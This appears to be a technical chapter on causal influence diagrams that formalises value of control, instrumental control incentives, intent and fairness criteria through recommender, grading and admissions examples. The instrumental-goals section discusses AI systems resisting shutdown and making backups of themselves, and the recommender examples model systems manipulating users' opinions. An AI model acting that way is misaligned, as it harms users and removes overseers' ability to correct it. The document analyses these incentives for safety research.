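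| Node | Ball arrives from a child | Ball arrives from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | goes to all parents and all children | goes to all children |
| Known | stops | goes back to all parents |

These rules restate d-separation, with the decision and the observations treated as known. The algorithm marks the directions in which it has sent the ball from each node and does not repeat them, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The requisite observations are the ones the ball reaches.

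When the grade predictor has the high school as an input, the ball starts at accuracy and goes to its two parents, the prediction and the grade. It stops at the prediction, which is known. From the grade it goes to education and then to the high school, where it stops because the school is known, so it never reaches gender. In the coded-message example, the ball goes from the utility to the answer, then down to the message and, because the message is known, back up to the key. If the message were hidden and had no link to the decision, the ball would stop at the message.

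The search also shows which probabilities are needed to find the best policy, namely those of the nodes from which the ball went on to the parents (here accuracy, grade and education). To choose the best predictions, the university would need to know how schools affect education and how education affects grades, but nothing about the racial make-up of the schools. Shachter's full version of the algorithm also accounts for nodes that are fixed functions of their parents. If the decision-maker knows all the parents of such a node, the node is in effect known too, which can close further paths.

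The chance variables that admit a response incentive are those that can be reached by tracing arrows backwards from the decision after deleting the links found nonrequisite in the search. For the grade predictor, these are high school and race.

James Fox and colleagues developed PyCID, an open-source Python library in which a user can write a causal influence diagram in code and analyse it automatically, so nobody has to analyse a large diagram by hand.

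## Which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence

A recommender system rewarded for clicks may get more of them by changing its users' opinions, so the effects of its decisions are probably a greater worry than the facts they depend on. Researchers use four terms for its possible reasons to change an opinion. The opinion has *value of control* if the system would gain from being able to set it directly. There is an *instrumental control incentive* (ICI) on the opinion if the system's decision affects clicks partly by changing it. The system *intends* to influence the opinion if that influence is why it chose its policy over another. There is an *impact incentive* on the opinion if every optimal policy changes it, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

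A small model of the recommender shows how these differ. Let D = 1 if the system shows polarising posts and D = 0 if it shows ordinary ones. The user's opinion O is 1 if polarised and 0 if not, and it follows the posts, so O = D. The number of clicks is U = 2 + 3O − D. A user with polarised opinions clicks three more times, but polarising posts are less appealing in themselves and get one fewer click.

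| Clicks | Opinion not polarised (O = 0) | Opinion polarised (O = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts (D = 0) | 2 | 5 |
| Polarising posts (D = 1) | 1 | 4 |

Because the opinion follows the posts, only two of these results can occur: 2 clicks with ordinary posts and 4 with polarising ones. The optimal policy is therefore D = 1. The other two results, 5 clicks and 1 click, would occur only if somebody separated the opinion from the posts, but the definitions of value of control, ICI and intent all depend on them.

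### Value of control

Decision analysts have used value of control since the 1980s as a counterpart to the value of information. Everitt and colleagues define it by letting the agent choose a new function g for a variable W in addition to a policy. W has positive value of control if this raises the best attainable expected utility:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g],

where U_g is the utility when g determines W. The new function may use only W's parents and its noise term, so it has to respect the graph. In the recommender, the system would set O = 1 and show ordinary posts. That yields 5 clicks instead of 4, so control of the opinion is worth one click.

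A graph admits positive value of control for W if and only if its minimal reduction, the graph without links from nonrequisite observations, contains a directed path from W to a utility node. In the fourth post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues apply this to Mr Jones, who now sees a weather forecast and notices whether his newspaper has arrived before he decides about the sprinkler. He would gain from controlling the weather, because it affects the grass. He would also gain from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate, even though it affects the grass only through his decision. The newspaper's only path to the grass also runs through his decision, but the minimal reduction removes that path because the newspaper is a nonrequisite observation, so he would gain nothing from controlling it.

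To prove soundness, suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from W to a utility node, and let the agent give W any function g. Some optimal policy for the altered problem uses only requisite observations. Under that policy W cannot affect utility, so the policy would achieve the same expected utility with W's original function, and the agent gains nothing from controlling W.

To prove completeness, suppose that there is such a path. If it avoids the decision, let W be 0, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let everything else be 0. Setting W to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, we can reuse the coded-message model used to prove the criterion for response incentives, except that W is now ordinarily 0, which erases the part of the message that the decision-maker needs. Setting W to 1 restores that part and raises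 the best expected utility from 0 to 1.

Value of control is too broad to predict what an agent will do, because it also covers variables the agent cannot influence. In an example from the 2020 preprint by Carey, Langlois and two co-authors, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no way to bring this about. Everitt and colleagues' fuller diagram of the recommender also includes the user's original opinions, which admit value of control because they affect later opinions and therefore clicks. The system cannot influence these original opinions, because the user held them before seeing the posts it chose.

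### Instrumental control incentives

For an ICI on a variable W, the agent must be able to influence W through its decision. The decision can be treated as two copies, one that affects the world only through W and another that affects it in every other way. There is an ICI on W if changing only the first copy would change the agent's expected utility. In the recommender, changing only that copy means showing polarising posts to a user who holds the opinions that ordinary posts would have produced. Clicks fall from 4 to 1, so there is an ICI on the user's opinion.

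The formal definition writes this nested counterfactual as U_{W_d}, the utility if W took its value under the decision d and everything else followed from the policy's actual decision. There is an ICI on W, in a situation where the agent observes the values pa, if for some alternative decision d

E_π*[U_{W_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

under every optimal policy π*. Statisticians call the difference a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through W. In the 2020 preprint's lecture example, there can be an ICI on attendance but none on illness among the students, because the lecturer's decision does not affect illness.

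A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on W if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node, and that path passes through W or ends at W.

*Soundness.* Suppose there is no such path. Then either there is no directed path from D to W, or there is none from W to a utility node, since otherwise the two could be joined. If there is no path from D to W, changing the decision does not change W under any setting of the noise, so W_d is the value W already has, and setting W to it leaves utility unchanged. If there is no path from W to a utility node, changing W does not affect utility. In both cases U_{W_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every setting ε of the noise, so the two expectations are equal under every policy.

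*Completeness.* Suppose there is a directed path from D through W to U. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Then U = D, so the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives U = 1. If D were 0, W would be 0. Setting W to 0 while keeping D = 1 makes every later variable on the path 0, including U. The nested counterfactual is therefore 0 instead of 1, so there is an ICI on W.

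Everitt and colleagues describe the ICI as a refinement of value of control, which is true of the graphs but not of every model. In a graph, any path from the decision through W to a utility node includes a path from W to that node, which never returns to the decision and so survives in the minimal reduction. In the copying model just used, however, there is an ICI on W but no value of control, because the agent can already make W equal to 1 by choosing D = 1 and would gain nothing from setting W directly.

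An ICI can also arise when an agent's influence lowers its utility. Suppose that U = 2 − O + 3D, so that polarising posts are popular but users with polarised opinions click less. The best policy is still D = 1, with 4 clicks, but the system would get 5 if the posts left opinions alone. There is an ICI on the opinion because the definition requires only that the two expectations differ. The system now has a reason to keep the opinion from changing.

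### Side-effects and impact incentives

Now let U = 2 + D, so that polarising posts attract one more click whatever the user's opinions are. The best policy is again D = 1, which now gets 3 clicks. It would still get 3 clicks if the opinion stayed at 0, so there is no longer an ICI on the opinion, and the agent would gain nothing by controlling it. The user's opinions still become polarised. Carey describes a realistic version, in which persuasive videos change people's preferences, but people would have clicked on them even with their original preferences.

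Records of what the system did may not show whether such an effect is instrumental or incidental. The original model, U = 2 + 3O − D, and an alternative, U = 2 + 2D, both predict 2 clicks for ordinary posts and 4 for polarising ones. Because O always equals D, no amount of data on posts, opinions and clicks could distinguish the two models, yet only the original has an ICI on the opinion. To find out which model is right, somebody would have to change opinions without changing the posts. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why the arrows must be fully causal. An ordinary influence diagram could leave out the arrow from opinion to clicks and still predict the result of every choice.

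Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover both kinds of effect. It requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above 0. There is an impact incentive on W if, under every optimal policy π, W ends up further than c from its baseline value for some setting ε of the noise:

δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε)) > c.

Carey's printed definition restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision, which must be a misprint, since no policy could change them. If the baseline is to show ordinary posts, the opinion moves from 0 to 1 under both U = 2 + 3O − D and U = 2 + D, so both models have an impact incentive. If the company already shows polarising posts and takes that as the baseline, neither model has an impact incentive, although the original model still has an ICI.

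A graph admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. If W is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so not every optimal policy changes W. Conversely, if both are downstream, let the decision D be 0 or 1 and copy its value along the paths to W and to the utility node. The best policy is then D = 1, which changes W from 0, its value under the baseline D = 0, to 1.

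This criterion rules out very little, because whenever the decision matters at all, the graph admits an impact incentive on everything the decision can affect. To learn more, a designer needs to quantify the size of the effect, which proposals to penalise impact also aim to limit.

### Intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates intent with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The paper compares this to direct intent in law. Indirect intent also covers almost certain side-effects of what a person directly intends, such as the loss of the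 car, and is therefore closer to an impact incentive.

Carey turns this test into a comparison between the agent's policy π* and a worse alternative π′. There is *additive intent* to influence W if W belongs to a set Z of variables for which

E_π′[U_{Z_π*}] ≥ E_π*[U],

and no smaller part of Z satisfies the same condition. This means that the alternative would have been at least as good if it had come with π*'s effects on Z. In the original recommender, ordinary posts with a polarised opinion would get 5 clicks, which is more than 4, so the system intends to influence the opinion.

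Carey also defines *subtractive intent*, which replaces the condition with

E_π*[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U].

Here the system also has subtractive intent, because the chosen policy would have been no better than the alternative if it had lost its effects on Z. Polarising posts would get 1 click if the opinion were unpolarised, against 2 for ordinary posts. With U = 2 + D, the system has neither kind of intent, because polarising posts get 3 clicks and ordinary posts get 2 whether or not the opinion is polarised.

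The definitions use a set Z because an agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough on its own. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to a charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. All three belong to Z. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, which does not belong to Z because she would keep the money if she already had the three benefits, even though she would then miss the newsletter.

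The graphical criterion for either kind of intent is the same as for an ICI. If W is not on a directed path from the decision to a utility node, then either the decision does not affect W or W does not affect utility. Fixing W in addition to the rest of Z therefore makes no difference, so W could be left out, which contradicts the requirement that Z be minimal. The copying model from the ICI proof also shows that the criterion is complete. In that model, the alternative D = 0 earns 0 but would earn 1 if W kept the value 1, and D = 1 would earn 0 if W were 0.

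| Notion | Present in a model if | The graph admits it if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | the agent could earn more by choosing W's function | the minimal reduction has a directed path from W to a utility node |
| ICI | under every optimal policy, utility would change if W had the value it takes under another decision | a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility node |
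| Intent (additive or subtractive) | the effect on W, alone or with others, accounts for the policy's advantage over an alternative | a directed path runs from the decision through W to a utility node |
| Impact incentive | every optimal policy moves W away from its baseline value | W and a utility node are both downstream of the decision |

The same graphs admit ICIs and intent, but a particular model may have one without the other. The table below varies the formula for clicks and keeps O = D. Polarising posts are optimal in every row, so there is always an impact incentive on the opinion relative to ordinary posts.

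| Clicks | Value of control | ICI | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3O − D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 + D | no | no | no | no |
| 2 − O + 3D | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 + O + D | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 + 2OD | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 + 2O + D − OD | no | yes | yes | no |

The row with 2 + 2OD is perhaps the most troubling. Users with polarised opinions click more, but only on polarising posts. There is no additive intent, because ordinary posts would get only two clicks from a user whose opinion was already polarised, yet it seems natural to say that the system polarises opinions to get more clicks. In the last row, a polarised user clicks four times on any post, while an unpolarised user clicks three times on polarising posts and twice on ordinary ones. The system would gain nothing from polarising posts if the user's opinion were polarised anyway,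 but it would still choose them if they had no effect on opinions.

Some of these answers change if the modeller adds one more node. Let P stand for the posts the user sees, so that P = D, and let clicks depend on P instead of directly on D. The system and the user are unchanged, but Z can now contain both O and P. With U = 2 + 2OP, the alternative D = 0 gives a utility of 4 if O and P both keep the value 1, but only 2 if just one of them does, so there is now additive intent to influence the opinion. With U = 2 + O + P, both kinds of intent appear where there was neither before. The extra node does not change the ICI. Anyone who tests for intent should therefore give every route from the decision to the utility its own node, or the test may miss an influence that is only part of the reason for a policy.

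### Earlier accounts and their problems

Additive intent comes from work on formalising people's intentions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, used influence diagrams with causal arrows and imagined deleting nodes to find the ones an agent meant to influence. Everitt and colleagues consider this definition more selective than the ICI because it picks out only variables that determine what the optimal policy does. They object that it is not fully formal and may not apply to every diagram.

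Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave a formal definition of intention in 2018, using structural causal models. They first define what it means to intend to influence a variable, which Carey shows is equivalent to additive intent. This does not identify which outcome the agent intends. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to influence whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome is possible under its policy, and no other possible outcome is better.

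Ward and colleagues argue that this addition gives wrong answers. In their recommender example, a user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the system can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their preference, and the system earns 1 when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system the most, but the system cannot cause this. Ward and colleagues report that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, and not in those where its choice of video keeps the user watching.

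Ward and colleagues therefore attach intentions to outcomes in particular settings of the noise. Their test guarantees outcomes in only some settings, and it requires the smallest sets of settings and outcomes that make the alternative as good as the chosen policy. Settings in which the user is asleep are excluded, because the user would have left the app running whatever the system showed. For the same reason, a spy who signals to lure submarines into a minefield does not intend them to go there when the signal fails and they choose that direction by chance. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

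Without the complication of sleep, their recommender also shows that a system can have intent where there is no ICI. It has two optimal policies, which are to match the user's preference or always to show addictive content. We can add a node A, which is 1 if the content has hooked the user and 0 otherwise. A system that matches preferences gets the same number of views whatever A is, so there is no ICI on A, because an ICI has to be present under every optimal policy. But if training produces the addictive policy, the system does intend to hook its users, compared with showing comedy to everyone, which only half of users would watch. This is because comedy would do just as well if the users were hooked anyway. When the graph excludes an ICI, it also excludes intent. But when only a calculation for a particular model shows that there is no ICI, a trained system may still be manipulating its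 users.

### What the agent believes and how it behaves

Unlike an ICI, intent depends on how the agent believes the world works, rather than on how it actually works. Philosophers have long discussed the case of Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In a model of the real world, hitting the pedestrian causes the death Louis wants. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so Ward and colleagues conclude that he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

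Similarly, suppose that clicks on a recommender's posts really follow U = 2 + 3O − D, but the system's internal model predicts them as 2 + 2D, with no effect from opinions. The system shows polarising posts under either model. Under the real model there is an ICI on the opinion, but the system does not intend to influence it. The real model is usually more relevant for forecasting what training will produce, because learning by trial and error favours polarising posts whether or not the system represents anybody's opinions. The system's beliefs matter more for assigning blame.

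An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also define a *behavioural* intent. An experimenter guarantees an outcome in the actual environment, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy changes. If the user's opinion were polarised whatever the posts, a recommender with U = 2 + 3O − D would switch to ordinary posts, because they would give it 5 rather than 4. A recommender with U = 2 + 2D would not change its policy. The experiment can therefore distinguish the two models when no record of clicks could, although for many systems it would require retraining in the altered environment.

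Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural intent and intent based on beliefs coincide if the system chooses optimally under every intervention and keeps a policy only when that policy earns strictly more than the alternatives. Without the second condition, the two kinds of intent can differ. If clicks depended only on the opinion, all posts would be equally good once the opinion was guaranteed. A system that kept showing polarising posts out of habit would then appear never to have intended to change the opinion.

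Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained by other researchers on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end of the level kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, so on this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it. Checking every combination of outcomes was not feasible, so the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. It may still have been one of several reasons.

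The tests on GPT-4, an older language model, used short sample conversations. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin instead. By the behavioural definition, this change means that GPT-4's first reply was intended to get an ambulance there.

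Another conversation shows that the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More probably, the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for. That sentence changed the system's information as well as the outcome, much as the stolen money in Heckerman and Shachter's example affected both a man's wealth and his conscience.

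### Instrumental goals

Well before anyone defined the ICI, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Everitt and colleagues chose the name "instrumental control incentive" with this idea in mind. Ward and colleagues consider it a key result that intent has the same graphical criterion as an ICI. They take this to show that their notion of intent corresponds to instrumental goals. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off. If the coffee depends on each of these, there is an ICI on all of them.

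But the shared criterion is weak evidence for such a match, because notions with the same criterion can disagree in particular models, as the variants of the recommender show. When U = 2 − O + 3D, there is an ICI on the opinion, but the system loses clicks when opinions are polarised, so no one would call polarised opinions its goal. The ICI identifies a variable but not which value of it would serve the agent. It also applies to the utility node itself, which is a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

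A more serious problem is that there may be no ICI when an agent has more than one means to the same end. Suppose that a system can make two backups of itself, B₁ and B₂, with a single decision, so that B₁ = B₂ = D, and that it earns 1 if at least one backup exists and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to make them. If B₁ took the value it would have had without the decision, B₂ would still exist and utility would still be 1, so there is no ICI on B₁, and by the same argument none on B₂. A designer who calculated the ICI for one variable at a time would wrongly conclude that the system had no incentive to make either backup. Carey's version of the definition applies to sets of variables, and there is an ICI on the two backups together. Both kinds of intent also apply to each backup individually.

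The ICI also does not capture the claim that instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning that agents with many different final goals share them. An ICI belongs to one model with one utility function, although Carey presents the two ideas as corresponding. Evidence of convergence would have to show an ICI on staying switched on across a wide range of utility functions, but the completeness proof supplies only one utility function for each graph. Even for a single system, whether there is an ICI can depend on what the modeller treats as the decision, as Carey finds with a program that learns to predict its own rewards. The graph gives a general result only in the negative case. If no directed path runs from the agent's decision through its off-switch to its utility, there is no ICI on the switch under any utility function that the graph allows.

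## Fairness as a property of the diagram

In the numerical model of the grade predictor, every optimal policy responds to race, because race affects which high school people attend. Whether that makes the predictor unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Statistical definitions are based on how the rates of predictions and outcomes compare between groups. Causal definitions are based on whether a person's race or sex affected the decision, and some also depend on the causal path by which it did.

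### Statistical definitions and their conflict

Let A be the sensitive attribute, which here divides people into groups 0 and 1. Let Y be the actual outcome, such as whether an applicant would graduate, and let Ŷ be a program's prediction of it. The best-known statistical definitions of fairness follow, with ⊥ now meaning independence in probability.

- *Independence*, or demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ A. Both groups receive the same distribution of predictions.
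- *Separation*, or equalised odds: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same outcome, predictions do not depend on the group.
- *Sufficiency*, or predictive parity: Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among people with the same prediction, outcomes do not depend on the group.

Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would graduate, and a college selects 80% of those who would graduate and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies separation. The college then selects 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 0, which violates independence. Among the people selected, 86% of those in group 1 and 73% of those in group 0 would graduate, which violates sufficiency.

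Two results in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) imply that the college could not have satisfied both separation and sufficiency. The gap in a variable here means its average in group 1 minus its average in group 0.

1. Under separation, let t be the share of future graduates whom the college selects and f the share of non-graduates. The gap in selection is then (t − f) times the gap in graduation, here 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
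2. Under sufficiency, let p be the share of selected people who would graduate and q the share of rejected people who would. The gap in graduation is then (p − q) times the gap in selection.
3. If both conditions hold and the groups differ in graduation, then (t − f)(p − q) = 1. Neither factor can be larger than 1 in size, so t − f is 1 or −1, and the predictions are either always right or always wrong.

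Ashurst and colleagues also prove a version for variables with more than two values. It implies that independence and sufficiency conflict too, whenever outcomes carry any information about the group.

### Counterfactual fairness

The graduation rates do not show why fewer people in group 0 would graduate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, argues that criteria based purely on probabilities cannot address how unfairness comes about. It proposes instead that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Everitt and colleagues write the condition for a SCIM as

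P_π(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = P_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations pa and attribute a that can occur. The left-hand side comes from the same three steps as the lawn's counterfactual, with the program's observations and the person's actual attribute as the evidence. Changing the attribute to a′ may also change other facts, such as the school the person would have attended, but not the policy.

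A counterfactually fair program may still use facts that the attribute affects. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses law-school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Suppose an applicant with the disability and one without it both score 160. According to the causal model, the first would have scored 170 without the disability and the second 150 with it. A program that averages each applicant's actual and counterfactual scores gives the first 165 and the second 155, and neither average would change if the applicant's disability status were different. Silva offers this kind of predictor in reply to Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who argued in 2022 that a counterfactually fair program would treat the first applicant as merely average.

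Silva shows that independence does not imply counterfactual fairness, contrary to Rosenblatt and Witter's 2023 claim that the two are equivalent. Suppose a test score is X = A XOR E, where A is the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1, and E is a fair coin. Half of each group scores 1, so selecting everyone who scores 1 satisfies independence, yet each individual would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Counterfactual fairness does not imply independence in general either. A counterfactually fair program may use a cause of the sensitive attribute, because changing the attribute does not change its causes, and the program's predictions may then differ between groups. Anyone who finds this unfair can add the cause to the list of sensitive attributes, but Silva insists that choosing this list is a value judgement that is not part of the definition.

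### Possible and incentivised unfairness

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to A if and only if there is a response incentive on A. Provided that every setting of the noise has positive probability, a policy that does not randomise is unfair exactly when it responds to A. If it does not respond, changing A never changes the decision, so the two probabilities in the definition are equal. If it does respond, changing A would have changed the decision for some possible person. Given what the program observes about that person, the actual decision is certain, but the counterfactual decision has a positive probability of being different.

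The published theorem also covers policies that randomise, but for these it needs a further assumption, such as that nothing in the model causes A. Suppose a background coin B determines the attribute, so A = B. A program sees a blank if A and B are both 1, and otherwise sees another fair coin, E. It scores 1 for reporting E correctly when E is visible, and 0 for any decision when it sees a blank. It is therefore optimal for the program to report E when it can and toss its own fair coin when it sees a blank. Under this policy, a person with A = 1 has an even chance of either decision. If A had been 0, the program would have reported E, which also gives an even chance. For a person with A = 0, B is also 0, so changing A would not produce a blank and the program would report E either way. This policy is counterfactually fair even though every optimal policy responds to A.

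Apart from such cases, the theorem distinguishes unfairness that is possible from unfairness that training rewards. Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if a directed path leads to it from A, which makes A an ancestor of the decision. A graph admits an incentive for unfairness only if such a path remains in the minimal reduction. Race and gender are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so the program could be unfair with respect to either. Only the path from race remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits no incentive for unfairness with respect to gender.

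When unfairness is possible but not incentivised, some optimal policy is fair, and a designer can insist on it without losing accuracy. But when every optimal policy is unfair, any fair policy has a lower expected utility, so the designer has to accept the loss or change the inputs or the objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that we can ask of any definition of fairness whether every optimal policy violates it.

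### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the attribute on the decision, which can be too strict. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but that within departments it accepted women at about the same rate as men, or sometimes a slightly higher one. Women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl's diagram has a direct arrow, sex → admission, and an indirect path, sex → department → admission. In the original 1975 analysis, a direct effect counted as unfair and an effect through the choice of department counted as fair.

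Suppose, with invented numbers, that one department accepts 60% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, regardless of sex, and that 70% of men but only 30% of women apply to the first. The university then accepts 48% of men and 32% of women. Some women who applied to the harder department would have applied to the easier one if they had been men, and would have been three times as likely to get in. The admissions are therefore counterfactually unfair, although neither department treats men and women differently.

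Path-specific fairness, which Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) developed, counts only effects along paths that somebody has labelled unfair. Let Π be the set of those paths. The path-specific counterfactual D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision that would result if the attribute took the value a′ along the paths in Π and kept its actual value everywhere else. The policy is fair if

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

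for every a′, where W contains the facts that make two people comparable. If Π contains only the direct arrow from sex to admission, one imagines the committee taking a woman for a man while her choice of department stays as it was. In the invented example nothing changes, so the policy is fair. If Π contains every path and W everything the decision-maker observes, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness for a yes-or-no decision.

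The labels can also divide paths that run through the same variable. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect the test score both through the applicant's preparation and directly, for instance through coaching. A college might accept the effect through preparation but not the effect of coaching. It would then recompute the test score with the opportunities the applicant would have had as a member of another race, but with the applicant's actual preparation. This is a nested counterfactual, like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

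No theorem determines which paths are fair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) leaves that decision to institutions and proposes measuring the harm along the remaining paths by simulating interventions and analyzing how sensitive the result is to the assumptions.

### Unfairness that a predictor adds

A predictor can treat groups differently even when the outcomes in its training data do not differ between them. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness. They measure it by comparing the gap in predictions with the gap in outcomes:

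ITV = |E[Ŷ | A=1] − E[Ŷ | A=0]| − |E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]|.

ITV stands for introduced total variation, and a positive value means that the predictions differ more between the groups than the outcomes do.

In a simple example, Y and A are independent fair coins, where Y = 1 means a person is qualified and A is the person's group. The only feature is X = max(Y, A), so everyone in group 1 has X = 1, while people in group 0 have X = 1 only if they are qualified. If X = 0, the person is unqualified. If X = 1, the person is qualified with probability 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is therefore Ŷ = X, which is right 75% of the time. It selects all of group 1 and half of group 0, so ITV is 0.5 although the groups are equally qualified.

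Suppose the program also observes A. X reveals exactly who is qualified in group 0 but nothing about who is qualified in group 1, where any way of choosing is right half the time. The best attainable accuracy is still 0.75, but the program can now reach it while selecting half of each group, by choosing the qualified people in group 0 and tossing a coin for each person in group 1.

| Policy | Accuracy | Selected, group 1 | Selected, group 0 | Qualified people selected, group 1 | Qualified people selected, group 0 |
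|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select if X = 1 | 0.75 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin toss in group 1, X in group 0 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Coin toss for everyone | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The policy in the middle row removes the disparity in selection, but qualified people in group 1 might well object. Half of them lose a place they would have had under the first policy, while every qualified person in group 0 is selected. ITV compares groups, so it doesn't guarantee anything about how individuals are treated.

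Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph admits an incentive for positive ITV if and only if an open path connects A to some requisite feature when no variable is known. Here the arrow A → X is such a path. Without such a path, some optimal predictor uses only features independent of A, so its predictions have no gap. Since most useful features have some connection with race or sex, the criterion rules out the incentive in very few cases.

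The choice of loss function can rule out more cases. For squared error and some other loss functions, which Ashurst and colleagues call P-admissible, the best prediction is the average outcome given the features, E[Y | features]. An incentive for positive ITV then also requires that A is not a feature and that the graph admits positive value of information for A. The proof averages the predictions over group a. If the features include A, or make A irrelevant to Y, then E[Y | features] equals E[Y | features, a] in that group. The average prediction is therefore E[Y | a], the group's average outcome, so predictions and outcomes have the same gap between groups.

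In the two-coin example, a program that minimizes squared error and sees only X predicts 2/3 when X = 1 and 0 when X = 0. Its average prediction is 2/3 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0. If the program also sees A, it predicts 1/2 for everyone in group 1 and the true outcome for everyone in group 0, so the average is 1/2 in both groups. Every optimal predictor with access to A closes the gap between the group averages under squared error, but under yes-or-no accuracy one optimal predictor closes it and another keeps it.

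Giving a program the sensitive attribute can thus make it fairer, contrary to the common advice to keep such data out. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a musical aptitude test that 90% of highly able women and 100% of highly able men pass. A program that minimizes squared error and is given only the result predicts success on a final test with probability 0.905 for anyone who passed and about 0.1 for anyone who failed. If it is also given the person's sex, the prediction for women who failed rises to 0.14, because some of them are able, and ITV falls from 0.04 to 0. The prediction for women who passed drops slightly, to 0.903, and they may reasonably object.

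The benefit can disappear when probabilities are converted into decisions. In another of their examples, 80% of men and 20% of women have a degree in mathematics and the rest have one in statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The gap between men and women in passing is 0.012, and predicted probabilities reproduce it exactly. An employer who accepts everyone with a predicted chance above 50% accepts all the mathematicians and no statisticians, so the gap in acceptance is 0.6. *Mind the Gap* (2024) splits this kind of amplification by causal path. In its example the optimal score is 0.1 + αx + βw, where x is the group and w another feature. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 turns a direct gap of α into α/β and an indirect gap of λβ into λ, so with β = 0.5 both gaps double. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting people at random in proportion to their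 scores would avoid this, but few employers would probably want to explain that to applicants.

Introduced unfairness also complicates the labelling of paths. Suppose that human reviewers give both degrees a score of 5, then add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. A program that is given only the degree learns to predict these scores. With the same split of degrees between the sexes, and equal numbers of men and women, its best predictions are 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. The only path from sex to prediction runs through the degree, which looks like a legitimate criterion, but the program marks statisticians down because most of them are women. The effect along this path is 0.72 in the predictions and 0 in the reviewers' scores. ITV does not detect this effect because the total gap falls from 2 to 0.72. A designer who removes only the direct effect of sex may therefore shift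 part of it onto a path labelled fair.

Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six nodes to find out how often the incentive arises. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general criterion under yes-or-no accuracy, and in 16% of those that met the stricter criterion under a P-admissible loss. Random probability tables are a poor guide to real data, so these figures show only that the criteria do not depend on rare coincidences.

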